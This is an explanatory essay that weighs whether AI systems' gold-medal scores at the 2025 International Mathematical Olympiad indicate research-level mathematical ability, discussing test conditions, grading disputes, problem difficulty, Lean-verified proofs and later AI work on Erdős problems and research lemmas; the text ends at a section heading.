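# Does AI gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad signal research-level mathematical ability?

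## What did AI achieve at the 2025 Olympiad, and how was it tested?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than 100 countries try to solve six hard problems and prove their answers. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their AI language models had scored 35 of a possible 42 points on that year's problems, the minimum for a gold medal. No AI system had reached the gold-medal threshold before, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025).

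A result like this could signal that the systems of July 2025 could already do the work of a research mathematician. Separately, it could signal that later systems would soon do that work, even if the 2025 systems could not.

"Research" also covers several kinds of work. Mathematicians prove lemmas, the small stated results that a larger proof needs. They solve recognised open problems that others have tried and failed to solve. They also choose which questions are worth asking and build theory around them. A system could be good at proving lemmas and useless at choosing questions, so it matters which kind of work people mean when they call a system "research-level".

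### The contest and its medals

Each country sends up to six students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems with only pen and paper. They may not talk to one another or to their team leader, but they may ask the invigilators what a problem's wording means. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles and a former IMO gold medallist, described these conditions in a post on Mastodon soon after the 2025 contest. Each answer is a proof, a written argument that can run to several pages, and earns up to seven points.

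The IMO calls its grading process coordination. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (2025) explained how it works, having been a coordinator in both years. Coordinators from the host country write a marking scheme for each problem before the exam. They and the student's team leader then read the script separately and meet to agree on a score, with the leader making the best honest case for the student.

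Medals depend on rank. About half the contestants receive one, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, under the regulations reproduced in Joseph Myers's *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026). The gold cutoff therefore moves with the difficulty of the exam. It was 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, according to the IMO's *Results* table, and no cutoff from 1996 to 2024 was higher than 35.

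The same table lists 630 contestants from 110 countries for 2025, of whom 72 won gold, 104 silver and 145 bronze. Five students had perfect scores. Almost nobody solved Problem 6. Marcus reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that six students solved it completely, 45 got one point and ten got between two and five. Chen judged the other five problems "surprisingly accessible", and about 45 students tied on 35 points. A typical 2025 gold medallist solved Problems 1 to 5 and made no progress on Problem 6, as did both AI systems.

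### OpenAI's result

OpenAI ran its model on the problems independently instead of entering the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The model was experimental and unreleased. Its developers described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps at length before answering, rather than a system for mathematics alone.

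The fullest account is an interview with two of the three team members, Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu, in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or mathematical software. It produced complete proofs for five problems and offered no answer to the sixth. Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof, and Wei said in the Himalaya Times (2025) that they did so independently. OpenAI, not the IMO, arranged this grading, but it also posted the proofs online for others to check.

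Wei and Hsu credited two ingredients. One was reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make better-scoring outputs more likely. Scoring is straightforward when a problem has one numerical answer to compare with a key. Proofs are harder to score because they have no such key, and a proof may be mostly right with a gap in the middle, or right but badly written. Hsu counted the ability "to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the project's main gains. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer tasks* noted that OpenAI was not disclosing the details of its method, so it is unclear how the company graded proofs during training.

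The other ingredient was test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a problem. Hsu said the team scaled this up from the equivalent of minutes to hours late in the project, and that the extra time "gave surprising gains". OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, ranked mathematics tests by how long a top human solver needs for one problem. This was about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, one minute for a harder set called MATH, ten minutes for an American high-school contest and 100 minutes for the IMO. The comparison extends a trend to argue about future ability, and is little evidence of what the July model could do with a problem that takes a person a year.

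The methods may well be general-purpose, but the team had the IMO in mind throughout. Wei also spoke of "a mad dash" over a few months to get a model ready for this contest.

### DeepMind's result

At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages, including Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The computation then took two to three days.

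In 2025 the company used an advanced version of its Gemini model in a mode called Deep Think. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the official problem statements and wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the 4.5-hour limit. The model scored 35 points, with full marks on the same five problems.

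DeepMind was more open than OpenAI about the help it gave its model. Deep Think uses "parallel thinking", which explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before giving an answer. DeepMind trained this version further with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, gave it "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems", and added general hints on approaching IMO problems to its instructions. Luong and Lockhart do not make clear whether the model could consult the corpus during the test. That would have been an aid no student had, whereas using the corpus only for training looks more like the years of practice problems that strong contestants do.

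### What the IMO confirmed

In DeepMind's announcement, IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the company's score of 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". DeepMind wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the results by the criteria they use for students. According to a note at the foot of the announcement, the IMO confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct, but did not review DeepMind's system, processes or underlying model.

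In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computation the companies used, whether any human took part, and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

Some people at the contest disliked even the limited claim. An Australian volunteer who helped with problem setting and grading, and who blogs as sragavan99 (2025), wrote in *IMO 2025* that calling AI solutions "officially graded" was misrepresentation at best. The volunteer argued that having a couple of individual graders verify some proofs is very different from submitting those proofs through the channels that all the officials endorse. The volunteer also described employees of an unnamed AI company approaching graders with laptops at the celebration dinner and asking for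 marks on the spot.

The complaint is about procedure and gives no reason to think DeepMind's proofs were wrong. Dolinar's statement is better support for them than an informal favour over dinner would be. But a student's score is negotiated between a leader and several coordinators under a confidential marking scheme, and a good deal of effort goes into marking scripts consistently. Nobody has published an account of how closely the AI grading followed that process.

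OpenAI and DeepMind also disagreed about when AI labs should have announced their results. OpenAI announced first, on Saturday 19 July, and DeepMind followed on Monday. The programmer Simon Willison put the two companies' explanations side by side in a 2025 link post with the same title as DeepMind's announcement. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that an IMO board member had asked the team to wait until after the award ceremony, that OpenAI had done so, and that no one had requested a later date. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the IMO Board had asked all AI labs to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the acclaim they were due.

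Both men could be right, because the Board's request may not have reached OpenAI's team. OpenAI had no official part in the event. Brown said that about two months earlier the IMO had offered OpenAI a version of the contest in Lean, which it declined, and that the IMO had never offered one in natural language.

In a harsher version of the story, the IMO had asked for a full week's silence and OpenAI posted before the closing ceremony. This version comes from a remark in the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that begins "According to a friend", so it is very weak evidence. Even sragavan99, in a critical post, puts the first announcement after the students had received their medals, though by less than an hour.

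### Proofs that a computer can check

Two other companies took the Lean route. The Harmonic Team (2025), in *Aristotle*, describe a system of that name which produced machine-verified solutions to the same five problems. (Aristotle would later have a part in work on open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.)

Aristotle begins by drafting a proof in ordinary prose. It breaks the draft into short lemmas, translates each into Lean and corrects the translations using error messages from the Lean software. A search program then tries to prove the lemmas one step at a time. If the main theorem is still unproved, the system keeps the lemmas it has proved, writes new ones and starts again. A separate program handles geometry. For the IMO, Harmonic ran many copies of this process in parallel with a model of more than 200 billion parameters, and retrained the model on its own attempts along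 the way.

People translated the six problem statements into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an unknown value, such as the constant in Problem 3, a language model with basic programming tools proposed answers before the proving started.

ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, took part with a similar system called Seed-Prover. Riehl says it solved four problems and achieved a silver-level result, while the Harmonic paper gives it a gold-level score. The most likely explanation is that ByteDance completed one more proof after the contest.

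A Lean check settles whether the proof establishes the formal statement, without requiring former medallists to grade it or readers to trust the company. For example, one of Aristotle's prose drafts for Problem 4 used "decreasing" in three senses: for sequences that fall at every step, sequences that never rise, and sequences that fall at some point. A reader could miss the inconsistency, but Lean rejects any argument that depends on it. Aristotle corrected the error while formalising the proof.

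After the check, someone still has to judge whether the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. A verified proof also doesn't show how long the search took, how many attempts failed or who helped. Riehl notes that the systems working in Lean needed days.

### Tao's objection

Tao made the best-known case for caution about comparing AI with students. He argued that an AI tool's ability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance it gets, and with how people report the results. He illustrated this by imagining changes to the conditions for a human team.

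Suppose the students get several days for each problem, and their leader rewrites the questions beforehand in a form they find easier. The leader might also give them calculators, textbooks, proof assistants and internet access, or let all six work on the same problem together and share their failed attempts. The leader might steer them towards promising approaches and away from hopeless ones, then collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best. If none were any good, the team could withdraw without anyone learning it had taken part.

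The students still write the solutions in every version, but a team that might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these versions. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI models with contestants, or with one another, unless someone other than the competing companies has set the test conditions. He added that he would not comment on self-reported results if the company had not disclosed its methods before the contest.

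Myers (2023) had proposed much the same rules for AI entrants in a Lean community discussion two and a half years before the contest. The problems would be new, training would finish before the contest, and the marking criteria would be public. Entrants would also declare their participation publicly in advance, so that failures would come to light along with successes.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

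In a technique known as best-of-n, a model produces *n* solutions to a problem and submits only the one judged best. A machine can do this easily, but a student working alone cannot. Riehl writes that AI models often work this way, and compares it to several students working separately and then meeting to pick one answer.

Suppose a model proves a given problem with probability 0.2 on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the selection is perfect. The chance that all 32 attempts fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself 32 times, about 0.0008. So the chance of submitting a correct proof is

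1 − 0.8³² ≈ 0.999,

or 99.9%. Over a whole paper the effect is more dramatic still. A model with a 0.2 chance on each of five problems would solve all five in a single sitting about once in 3,000 tries. With 32 attempts at each problem it would do so more than 99% of the time.

Real systems fall short of this for two reasons. First, attempts by the same model are not independent, because they share the same gaps. If a model succeeds 40% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half, its average success rate per attempt is still 20%, but it will never solve more than half the problems, however many attempts it makes. Problem 6 seems to have been one that the 2025 systems could not solve with more attempts.

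Selecting a correct proof is also unreliable, at least when the proofs are written in prose. If the judge accepts every correct proof but also accepts one in ten wrong proofs, and the system submits one of the accepted proofs at random, the success rate in the original example drops from 99.9% to about 71%. This problem nearly disappears in Lean because the computer rejects every faulty proof, which is a large part of why running many copies in parallel suits a system like Aristotle.

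How attempts were counted affected reports of AI results on the 2025 problems. MathArena, a project that tests publicly available models, ran several of them on the exam. Riehl wrote that none of five such models produced a completely correct solution. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* counted the best of four attempts and reported that one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved a problem.

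### Which conditions the companies met

The table compares the changes Tao imagined with the public information about three of the systems. Nearly all of that information comes from the companies' own statements.

| Advantage over a student | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time on the clock | No | No | Yes, days |
| Reworded problems | No | No | Yes, hand translation into Lean |
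| Tools or internet | No | No | Yes, Lean and programming tools |
| Attempts that share progress | Not public | Yes, parallel thinking | Yes |
| Hints | None reported | Yes, general ones | None reported |
| Choosing among finished attempts | Not public | Not public | Yes, with Lean as judge |
| Freedom to hide a failure | Yes, it had not entered | Less, since the IMO knew of its entry | Unclear |

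OpenAI and DeepMind did well on the conditions that are easiest to state: the time limit, the problem wording and the ban on tools. DeepMind's 2024 systems had failed these same conditions, so the improvement in one year was real. But a limit of four and a half hours constrains a company much less than a student, because the company can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. Neither company said how many copies it ran or what they cost. Tao had also asked for methods to be disclosed in advance, and neither company did this.

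This matters a great deal when comparing AI with teenage contestants, and "gold medal" is a generous name for what the companies showed. A mathematician who needs a lemma will not much mind if a machine discards 31 bad proofs before finding a good one, provided that somebody can tell which one is good and the cost is acceptable. Tao gives an example in which one attempt costs $1,000 and succeeds a fifth of the time. A solution then costs $5,000 on average, but a company that reports only its successful runs makes it appear to cost $1,000.

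## Does solving contest problems show an ability to do research?

The five problems that OpenAI's and DeepMind's systems solved were fairly easy by Olympiad standards. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems from 5 to 50 in steps of five. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) puts 25 in the middle and describes it as the lowest rating that could trouble team members from the top countries.

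Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI used these ratings in August 2025 to argue that the gold medals revealed little about progress. The table lists the rating of each 2025 problem and summarizes Burnham's notes on it.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | Burnham's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics, with some geometry | 5 | One insight is enough for a person; AI needed a lot of algebra |
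| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Laborious for people and AI |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works, and AI took it |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward checking of cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works, and AI took it |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Very hard; AI did not find the answer |

An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 exam had only one hard problem, which Chen rated 50, the top difficulty rating and one Chen has given only two other problems since 2000. No problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the exam could not show where in that range problems became too hard for the systems.

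Earlier systems had already solved problems in the range. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USAMO, the American national olympiad. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof had solved one rated 40, which asked for a proof that any function with one property also has another. A person would build up general facts about such functions, but AlphaProof applied the given property over and over. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI described its proof as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. AlphaProof failed on both of the 2024 combinatorics problems, which seem to have no solution of this kind.

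### How close public models already were

The public models available in July 2025 were also closer to gold than their scores suggest. *MathArena* (2025) puts the best public models at slightly under 40% on the 2025 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best one released before the contest, scored 31.6%. It solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. For these scores, each model made 32 attempts at a problem and selected the best by its own judgment.

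Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got much more out of the same model without further training by using a scaffold, software that leads a model through many steps. The model drafts a proof, then reviews and improves it. This second pass matters because Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning per query, too few for a typical IMO problem. The scaffold then uses a different prompt to have the model list errors and gaps without fixing them, and the model revises the proof in response. This cycle repeats, and the scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times.

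With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six problems, as did xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out after the contest. Marcus pointed out that the first version of the work included hints specific to two of the problems. But hints can't explain the scaffold's results on a later university contest, which took place after Huang and Yang had released their code. MathArena found that the scaffold raised Gemini's score on that contest from 57.7% to 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants.

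So a public model already had much of the gold-medal ability, and careful use of more computation could bring it out. This supports Burnham's view that the medals were an incremental step. It also means that a model's score on a single attempt can badly understate its ability, which is a reason to be careful about concluding that models can't do research.

### Problem 3 and Problem 6

Problem 3 is an example of what Burnham meant by "just do what's obvious". It concerns functions *f* that take positive integers to positive integers, with the rule that *f*(*a*) divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for every *a* and *b*, where ^ marks a power. The task is to find the smallest number *c* such that *f*(*n*) is never more than *c* times *n*. The rule holds for all *a* and *b*, so it is natural to try simple values.

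1. Set *a* and *b* both equal to *n*. The rule then implies that *f*(*n*) divides *n*^*n*, so *f*(*n*) has no prime factors that *n* lacks.
2. Try primes. If *f*(*p*) is anything other than 1 for some odd prime *p*, a short argument about remainders forces *f*(*n*) = *n* for every *n*. For that function, *c* = 1 is enough.
3. Otherwise *f*(*r*) = 1 for every odd prime *r*. Suppose such an *r* divides *f*(*n*). Setting *a* = *n* and *b* = *r* shows that *r* divides *r*^*n* − 1, which is impossible. So *f*(*n*) is a power of 2.
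4. Set *b* = 3. Now *f*(*n*) divides 3^*n* − 1. When *n* is even, the largest power of 2 that divides 3^*n* − 1 is four times the largest that divides *n*, so *f*(*n*) is at most 4*n*. When *n* is odd, step 1 makes *f*(*n*) odd, so it must be 1.
5. Find a function that reaches the limit. One that equals 1 at odd numbers, 16 at 4, and 2 at all other even numbers obeys the rule, and 16 is four times 4. So *c* = 4.

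Chen's solution goes through these five stages, and according to Epoch AI, both companies' proofs do too, with minor variations. Each stage takes skill, but it also produces a fact that suggests what to try next.

Problem 6 has no such clues to its solution. It asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, compared with 4,048 for an obvious guess, which is to leave a diagonal uncovered.

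On a 4 × 4 grid, leaving the diagonal uncovered takes six tiles, but five are enough if the gaps in rows 1 to 4 are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3. A 2 × 2 tile then fits in the middle with four dominoes around it. A solver has to find the large version of this pattern and then prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles. zhangshaojia07 (2026), in *20260206 notes on imo 2025*, treats the gaps as a reordering of the numbers 1 to 2025 and applies the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, which guarantees long rising or falling sequences inside any such reordering. The question doesn't mention sequences, and even this blogger, who had found the best arrangement, needed a forum post to finish the proof.

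In Sequoia Capital's July 2025 interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI doubted that he could have solved the failed problem himself, even with months of work and a big hint. Wei said that combinatorics often needs "leaps of insight", and that the models were better at problems made of many smaller steps. Models soon overcame that limit on contest problems. MBI Deep Dives' *From an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance* quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Pro solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad at the first attempt.

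### What was new in 2025

Burnham did credit the 2025 systems with reliability. They had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary prose that no computer could check for them. (Each of OpenAI's may still have been the best of many attempts, since Noam Brown said in the Sequoia interview that the method included parallel computation.)

Reliability matters even more in research because research proofs are long. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, considers an argument of 1,000 steps in which a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that the whole argument is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the model instead makes one error in 10,000 steps, that probability rises to about 90%. A seemingly small gain in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.99%, could therefore make much longer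 proofs possible. Five short proofs can't show whether a model has reached that level, because a model with the 1% error rate would still get all five right about 8% of the time if each had 50 steps.

The pace of progress also surprised people, even those who thought the problems were easy. Before the contest, Burnham had given a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6. Two of them solved Problem 3. It was easier than Burnham had expected, which explains part of the error. But Burnham had also forecast bronze or silver as the most likely medal, and Wei had thought a 2025 gold "really unlikely" when joining OpenAI. These missed forecasts are some evidence about how soon later systems would improve, but hardly any about whether the July systems could do research.

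### From 100 minutes to 1,500 hours

The most direct argument that research would come next extrapolates from OpenAI's ranking of tests by human solving time, which runs from 0.1 minutes for grade-school problems to 100 minutes for the IMO. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Wei estimated that a research result takes a mathematician about 1,500 hours. That is 900 times the IMO figure, or slightly less than three more tenfold increases. By Wei's account, models had made the previous three tenfold increases in about two years. At the same pace, they would reach 1,500-hour problems around the summer of 2027.

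Wei called the distance to a real research breakthrough a "very intimidating gap" and said the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, were "still very far away".

One weakness of the extrapolation is that human time leaves out much of what makes a problem hard for a model. Students get the same 90 minutes on average for every IMO problem, yet the systems solved Problem 3 and made no progress on Problem 6. All four tests in the ranking also consist of questions with known answers, while a research problem may have no known answer.

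Kontorovich nevertheless took seriously the possibility that moving from school mathematics to research "may simply require scaling up" the length of reasoning that a model can sustain. He loosely compared mathematical ability to chess ratings, placing elite school mathematics at 2300, a new PhD at 2500 and the greatest mathematicians above 2800. If progress works like this, AI should first prove short lemmas from current papers, then solve problems that take weeks, and then ones that take years, without stalling for long at the limit of school mathematics.

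### Gold medallists and Fields medallists

Among people, success at the IMO is correlated with success in research. Huang and Yang counted 11 IMO gold medallists among the 34 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, from 1990 to 2022. They also cite an estimate that an IMO gold medallist is 50 times as likely as a PhD graduate of a top-ten mathematics programme to win a Fields Medal.

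The correlation between contest success and later research success is strong, but it describes people who then spent years learning advanced mathematics. A student's medal is evidence of quick reasoning, persistence and a taste for hard problems, which all help in research. A model could get the same score with a different mix of abilities.

There is good evidence that the mixture was different in 2025. Problem 1 was the easiest on the exam for people. It concerns lines that cover a triangle of grid points, and the key is to see that one line must run along a side, so deleting it leaves a smaller triangle. According to Epoch AI, none of the public models that MathArena tested solved it, though Gemini solved Problem 3, which was rated much harder. The two gold-level systems used paragraphs of algebra to prove the same step that Chen proved in a sentence. If the order of difficulty differs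 this much between people and models on one exam, a medal can't indicate the same thing about a model's later work as it does about a student's.

Models also have far more knowledge to draw on than students do. Burnham warned before the contest that a model might solve a problem by drawing on a niche article that no contestant would have read. On one 2025 USAMO problem, models' answers made a link to Gabriel graphs, an obscure topic, although this was not enough to solve it. When a model uses existing knowledge in place of a step that a student would have to invent, the solution shows less reasoning ability than the score implies.

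However, this objection also gives some reason to think a model could do research. Mathematicians are allowed to use the literature, and some open questions remain open because nobody who knew the right technique has looked at them. A model with wide knowledge and fairly shallow reasoning could settle many of these. It would do best where known methods are enough, and worst on problems like the 2025 Problem 6, which require an unfamiliar way of seeing the question.

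### What the contest left out

In a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt called the gold "obviously immensely impressive", but noted that good research takes months or years, requires long-term planning and consistency, and has little training data. The rewards are also unclear. A mathematician three weeks into a problem often can't tell whether the work so far is progress. This uncertainty also complicates training, because reinforcement learning depends on scoring attempts.

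Litt said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. An AI proof arrived 16 months later. But Litt had also written that some or all of the obstacles might be overcome soon, or might have been already. The comment warned against reading too much into one result, and it could be tested by seeing whether AI can keep a long project on course without a person choosing the direction.

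Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote in Jiang's forum thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Emily Riehl later quoted this remark in Scientific American but left out what followed, where Buzzard said he had "no opinions on whether things will scale" and thought it a big open question.

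The comparison is weaker for a language model than for an undergraduate, because the young Buzzard had not yet learned the mathematics the researchers were using, and a model has seen a great deal of it in training. Andy Jiang replied in the same thread that even a medallist with no research knowledge could be useful if available at all hours, because a mathematician's confusion sometimes comes down to a toy example or a self-contained question of about IMO difficulty. If Jiang was right, AI would be useful for proving stated lemmas well before it could carry out a research project.

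The chatbots Riehl had tried tended to be correct on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". All of them made the same false assumption about idempotents (operations that have no further effect when repeated) in infinite-dimensional category theory, Riehl's specialty. Such questions test research ability more directly than any contest problem, although Riehl does not report trying the unreleased gold-level systems. If such mistakes persisted, mathematicians would see many polished but false proofs in specialised fields, and would need Lean or an expert to catch them.

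In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown described one small test on research mathematics. A Stanford professor had been sending him the same hard problem after each release of a reasoning model, and did so again after the Olympiad. The model still did not solve it, but it now reported that it had not found a solution instead of giving a wrong one. This is only one problem, but the result does not support the idea that the July model already had research-level mathematical ability.

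The fullest comparison of contests and research came much later, from someone who builds AI systems for mathematics. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, compares contests with chess, because they have a fixed syllabus, a guaranteed solution to every problem and a large archive to practise on. Liu lists five ways in which research differs:

- **Open scope.** A research problem may have no solution, or none that existing methods can reach.
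- **Generalisation.** Contest techniques work again on new problems, while a research problem may need a new idea.
- **Long horizon.** Proofs can run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong lemma wastes everything built on it.
- **Sparse reward.** It is hard to tell whether a partial result is useful or a long proof fully correct.
- **Noisy data.** Published papers contain errors, and they leave out the failed attempts and the intuition behind the successful ones.

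These differences apply unequally to the three kinds of research. A lemma that someone has already proved is much like a contest problem, because it is true and a proof exists, often a short one. All five differences matter for an open problem. Choosing questions is even less like the IMO, where a committee chooses the problems. Brown conceded in July 2025 that coming up with problems was "still a challenge" for models, but saw no fundamental barrier.

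Liu's list is more useful as a guide to the order in which AI should gain research abilities, first proving lemmas, then solving open problems, and finally choosing questions. It can't prove that contest skill leads nowhere, because Liu was writing in November 2026, when AI was already, according to the notes, "very good at solving problems and generating proofs".

In July 2025, people disagreed about how soon AI would be able to do research-level mathematics. In Justin Asher's forum thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), Jiang reasoned that if OpenAI's methods really transferred easily to research, the company should be proving conjectures within months. Asher thought it "not unlikely" that AI would be far better than the best human mathematicians in a year or two. Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI would produce "world-class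 mathematicians" within a year.

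## How did AI do on research problems in the months after the gold?

The first prominent claim of a research success after the Olympiad was wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science programme, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, some minor and some famous. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a public website and marks each one open or solved.

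Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. Bloom's website can list a problem as "open" even if a solution has been published. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of the label as roughly meaning that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one.

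GPT-5 had therefore shown none of the three kinds of research ability, but its searches were still useful, because a mathematician could waste months on a problem that has already been solved. Solutions can be very hard to find when their authors use different terms or don't know that Erdős asked the question. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have noticed.

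### Two Erdős problems from January 2026

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs for several problems marked open, and Harmonic's Aristotle translated them into Lean. People chose the problems and passed the proofs between the two systems. The Lean check left little doubt that the proofs were correct, but it couldn't show whether they were new or important.

Problem 397 is about central binomial coefficients. Write B(*n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of these numbers to equal another such product, with no *n* used twice. There are infinitely many, because

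B(*a*) × B(2*a* + 2) × B(8*a*² + 8*a* + 1) = B(*a* + 1) × B(2*a*) × B(8*a*² + 8*a* + 2)

for every positive integer *a*, and no *n* repeats once *a* is at least 2. The identity follows in a few lines from the fact that B(*n* + 1) is 2(2*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1) times B(*n*).

The problem turned out to be nearly identical to one that China used in 2012 to select its IMO team. A strong school student could therefore have solved this "open problem", and the model may have seen the solution in training.

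GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem 728 is better evidence of research ability, because the problem was really open, though it had received little attention. It asks how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* when *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where ! marks a factorial. Liu classes it as open but minor, and says known methods were enough to solve it. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones and seems inspired by the work of number theorist Carl Pomerance.

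### Search programs and research assistants

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also produced new mathematics in this period, by a method quite unlike an Olympiad contestant's. It searches for good examples, such as an arrangement of points or a shape with a large area:

1. People write a program that gives any candidate example a score.
2. A language model proposes programs that construct or search for candidates.
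3. A computer runs these programs and scores what they produce.
4. The system keeps the best programs, and the model modifies them to make the next batch.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several cases.

AlphaEvolve's results are little evidence of whether contest skill carries over to research, because it gets a numerical score after every attempt and can make progress through thousands of small changes without proving anything. On Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, such a system could search for good tilings, but someone would still have to prove that no better one exists. DeepMind's systems divided the work this way on one problem, about sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a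 construction, Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof checked the proof in Lean.

OpenAI's evidence from the same month comes from experts using a chatbot. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reported four new mathematical results, all of which the human authors checked.

In one case, GPT-5 helped Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke solve Erdős Problem 848 for large *N*. The problem asks for the largest set of whole numbers up to *N* such that multiplying any two of them, or one by itself, and adding 1 always gives a multiple of a square larger than 1. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, in steps of 25, have this property because every result is a multiple of 25. Sawhney and Sellke had most of a proof that no larger set works when *N* is large. GPT-5 suggested how a single number outside the pattern would restrict the others, and they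 used the idea to finish the proof.

In another case, Christian Coester asked about the limits of algorithms that must act without knowing what comes next, and GPT-5 found an example on which a standard method performs badly. The other two results were about small patterns inside trees (networks without loops) and networks that grow over time. For these results, the researchers supplied precise questions and checked the proofs.

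These results show that GPT-5 could supply a missing step when an expert knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. Supplying such a step is closest to proving lemmas. The paper is a collection of successes, so it can't show how often such requests fail.

### What the gold-medal model could already do

DeepMind's next project tested the link between contests and research much more directly. Its developers tried to turn the version of Gemini Deep Think that had won gold into a research system called Aletheia. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes this work and reports two research questions that the gold-medal model answered itself.

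The first came from Tony Feng, who co-leads the project, and the mathematicians Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang. They were studying a formula that connects the "volumes" of certain geometric spaces with L-functions, functions that encode arithmetic information. The exact formula depends on constants called eigenweights. The three had already calculated one family of eigenweights, and DeepMind used that calculation as a private test. Every earlier model failed, but the gold-medal model got the right answer. The mathematicians preferred its proof to their own and put it in their paper.

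The second question came from computer scientists trying to bound the running time of an algorithm. They needed to know how certain combinations of numbers are spread among the intervals between powers of two. The number theorist Carlo Pagano, with some effort, proved a bound that was good enough for their purpose, using an advanced result called Siegel's lemma. The gold-medal model also found a valid proof.

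These two cases are the best evidence that a July 2025 system already had some research-level ability. Both involved lemmas that mathematicians had stated precisely and already proved. Feng and colleagues warn that such successes were rare, and that AI made no progress on its own on most problems in the wider test. So the gold-medal model could sometimes prove a research lemma, but not reliably.

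More computation helped the model on PhD-level exercises, as it had on Olympiad problems, but its accuracy on the exercises stayed much lower. Experts found that mistakes and invented facts made the model ineffective on longer arguments. The team concluded that test-time compute would not be enough to reach research mathematics.

### How Aletheia works

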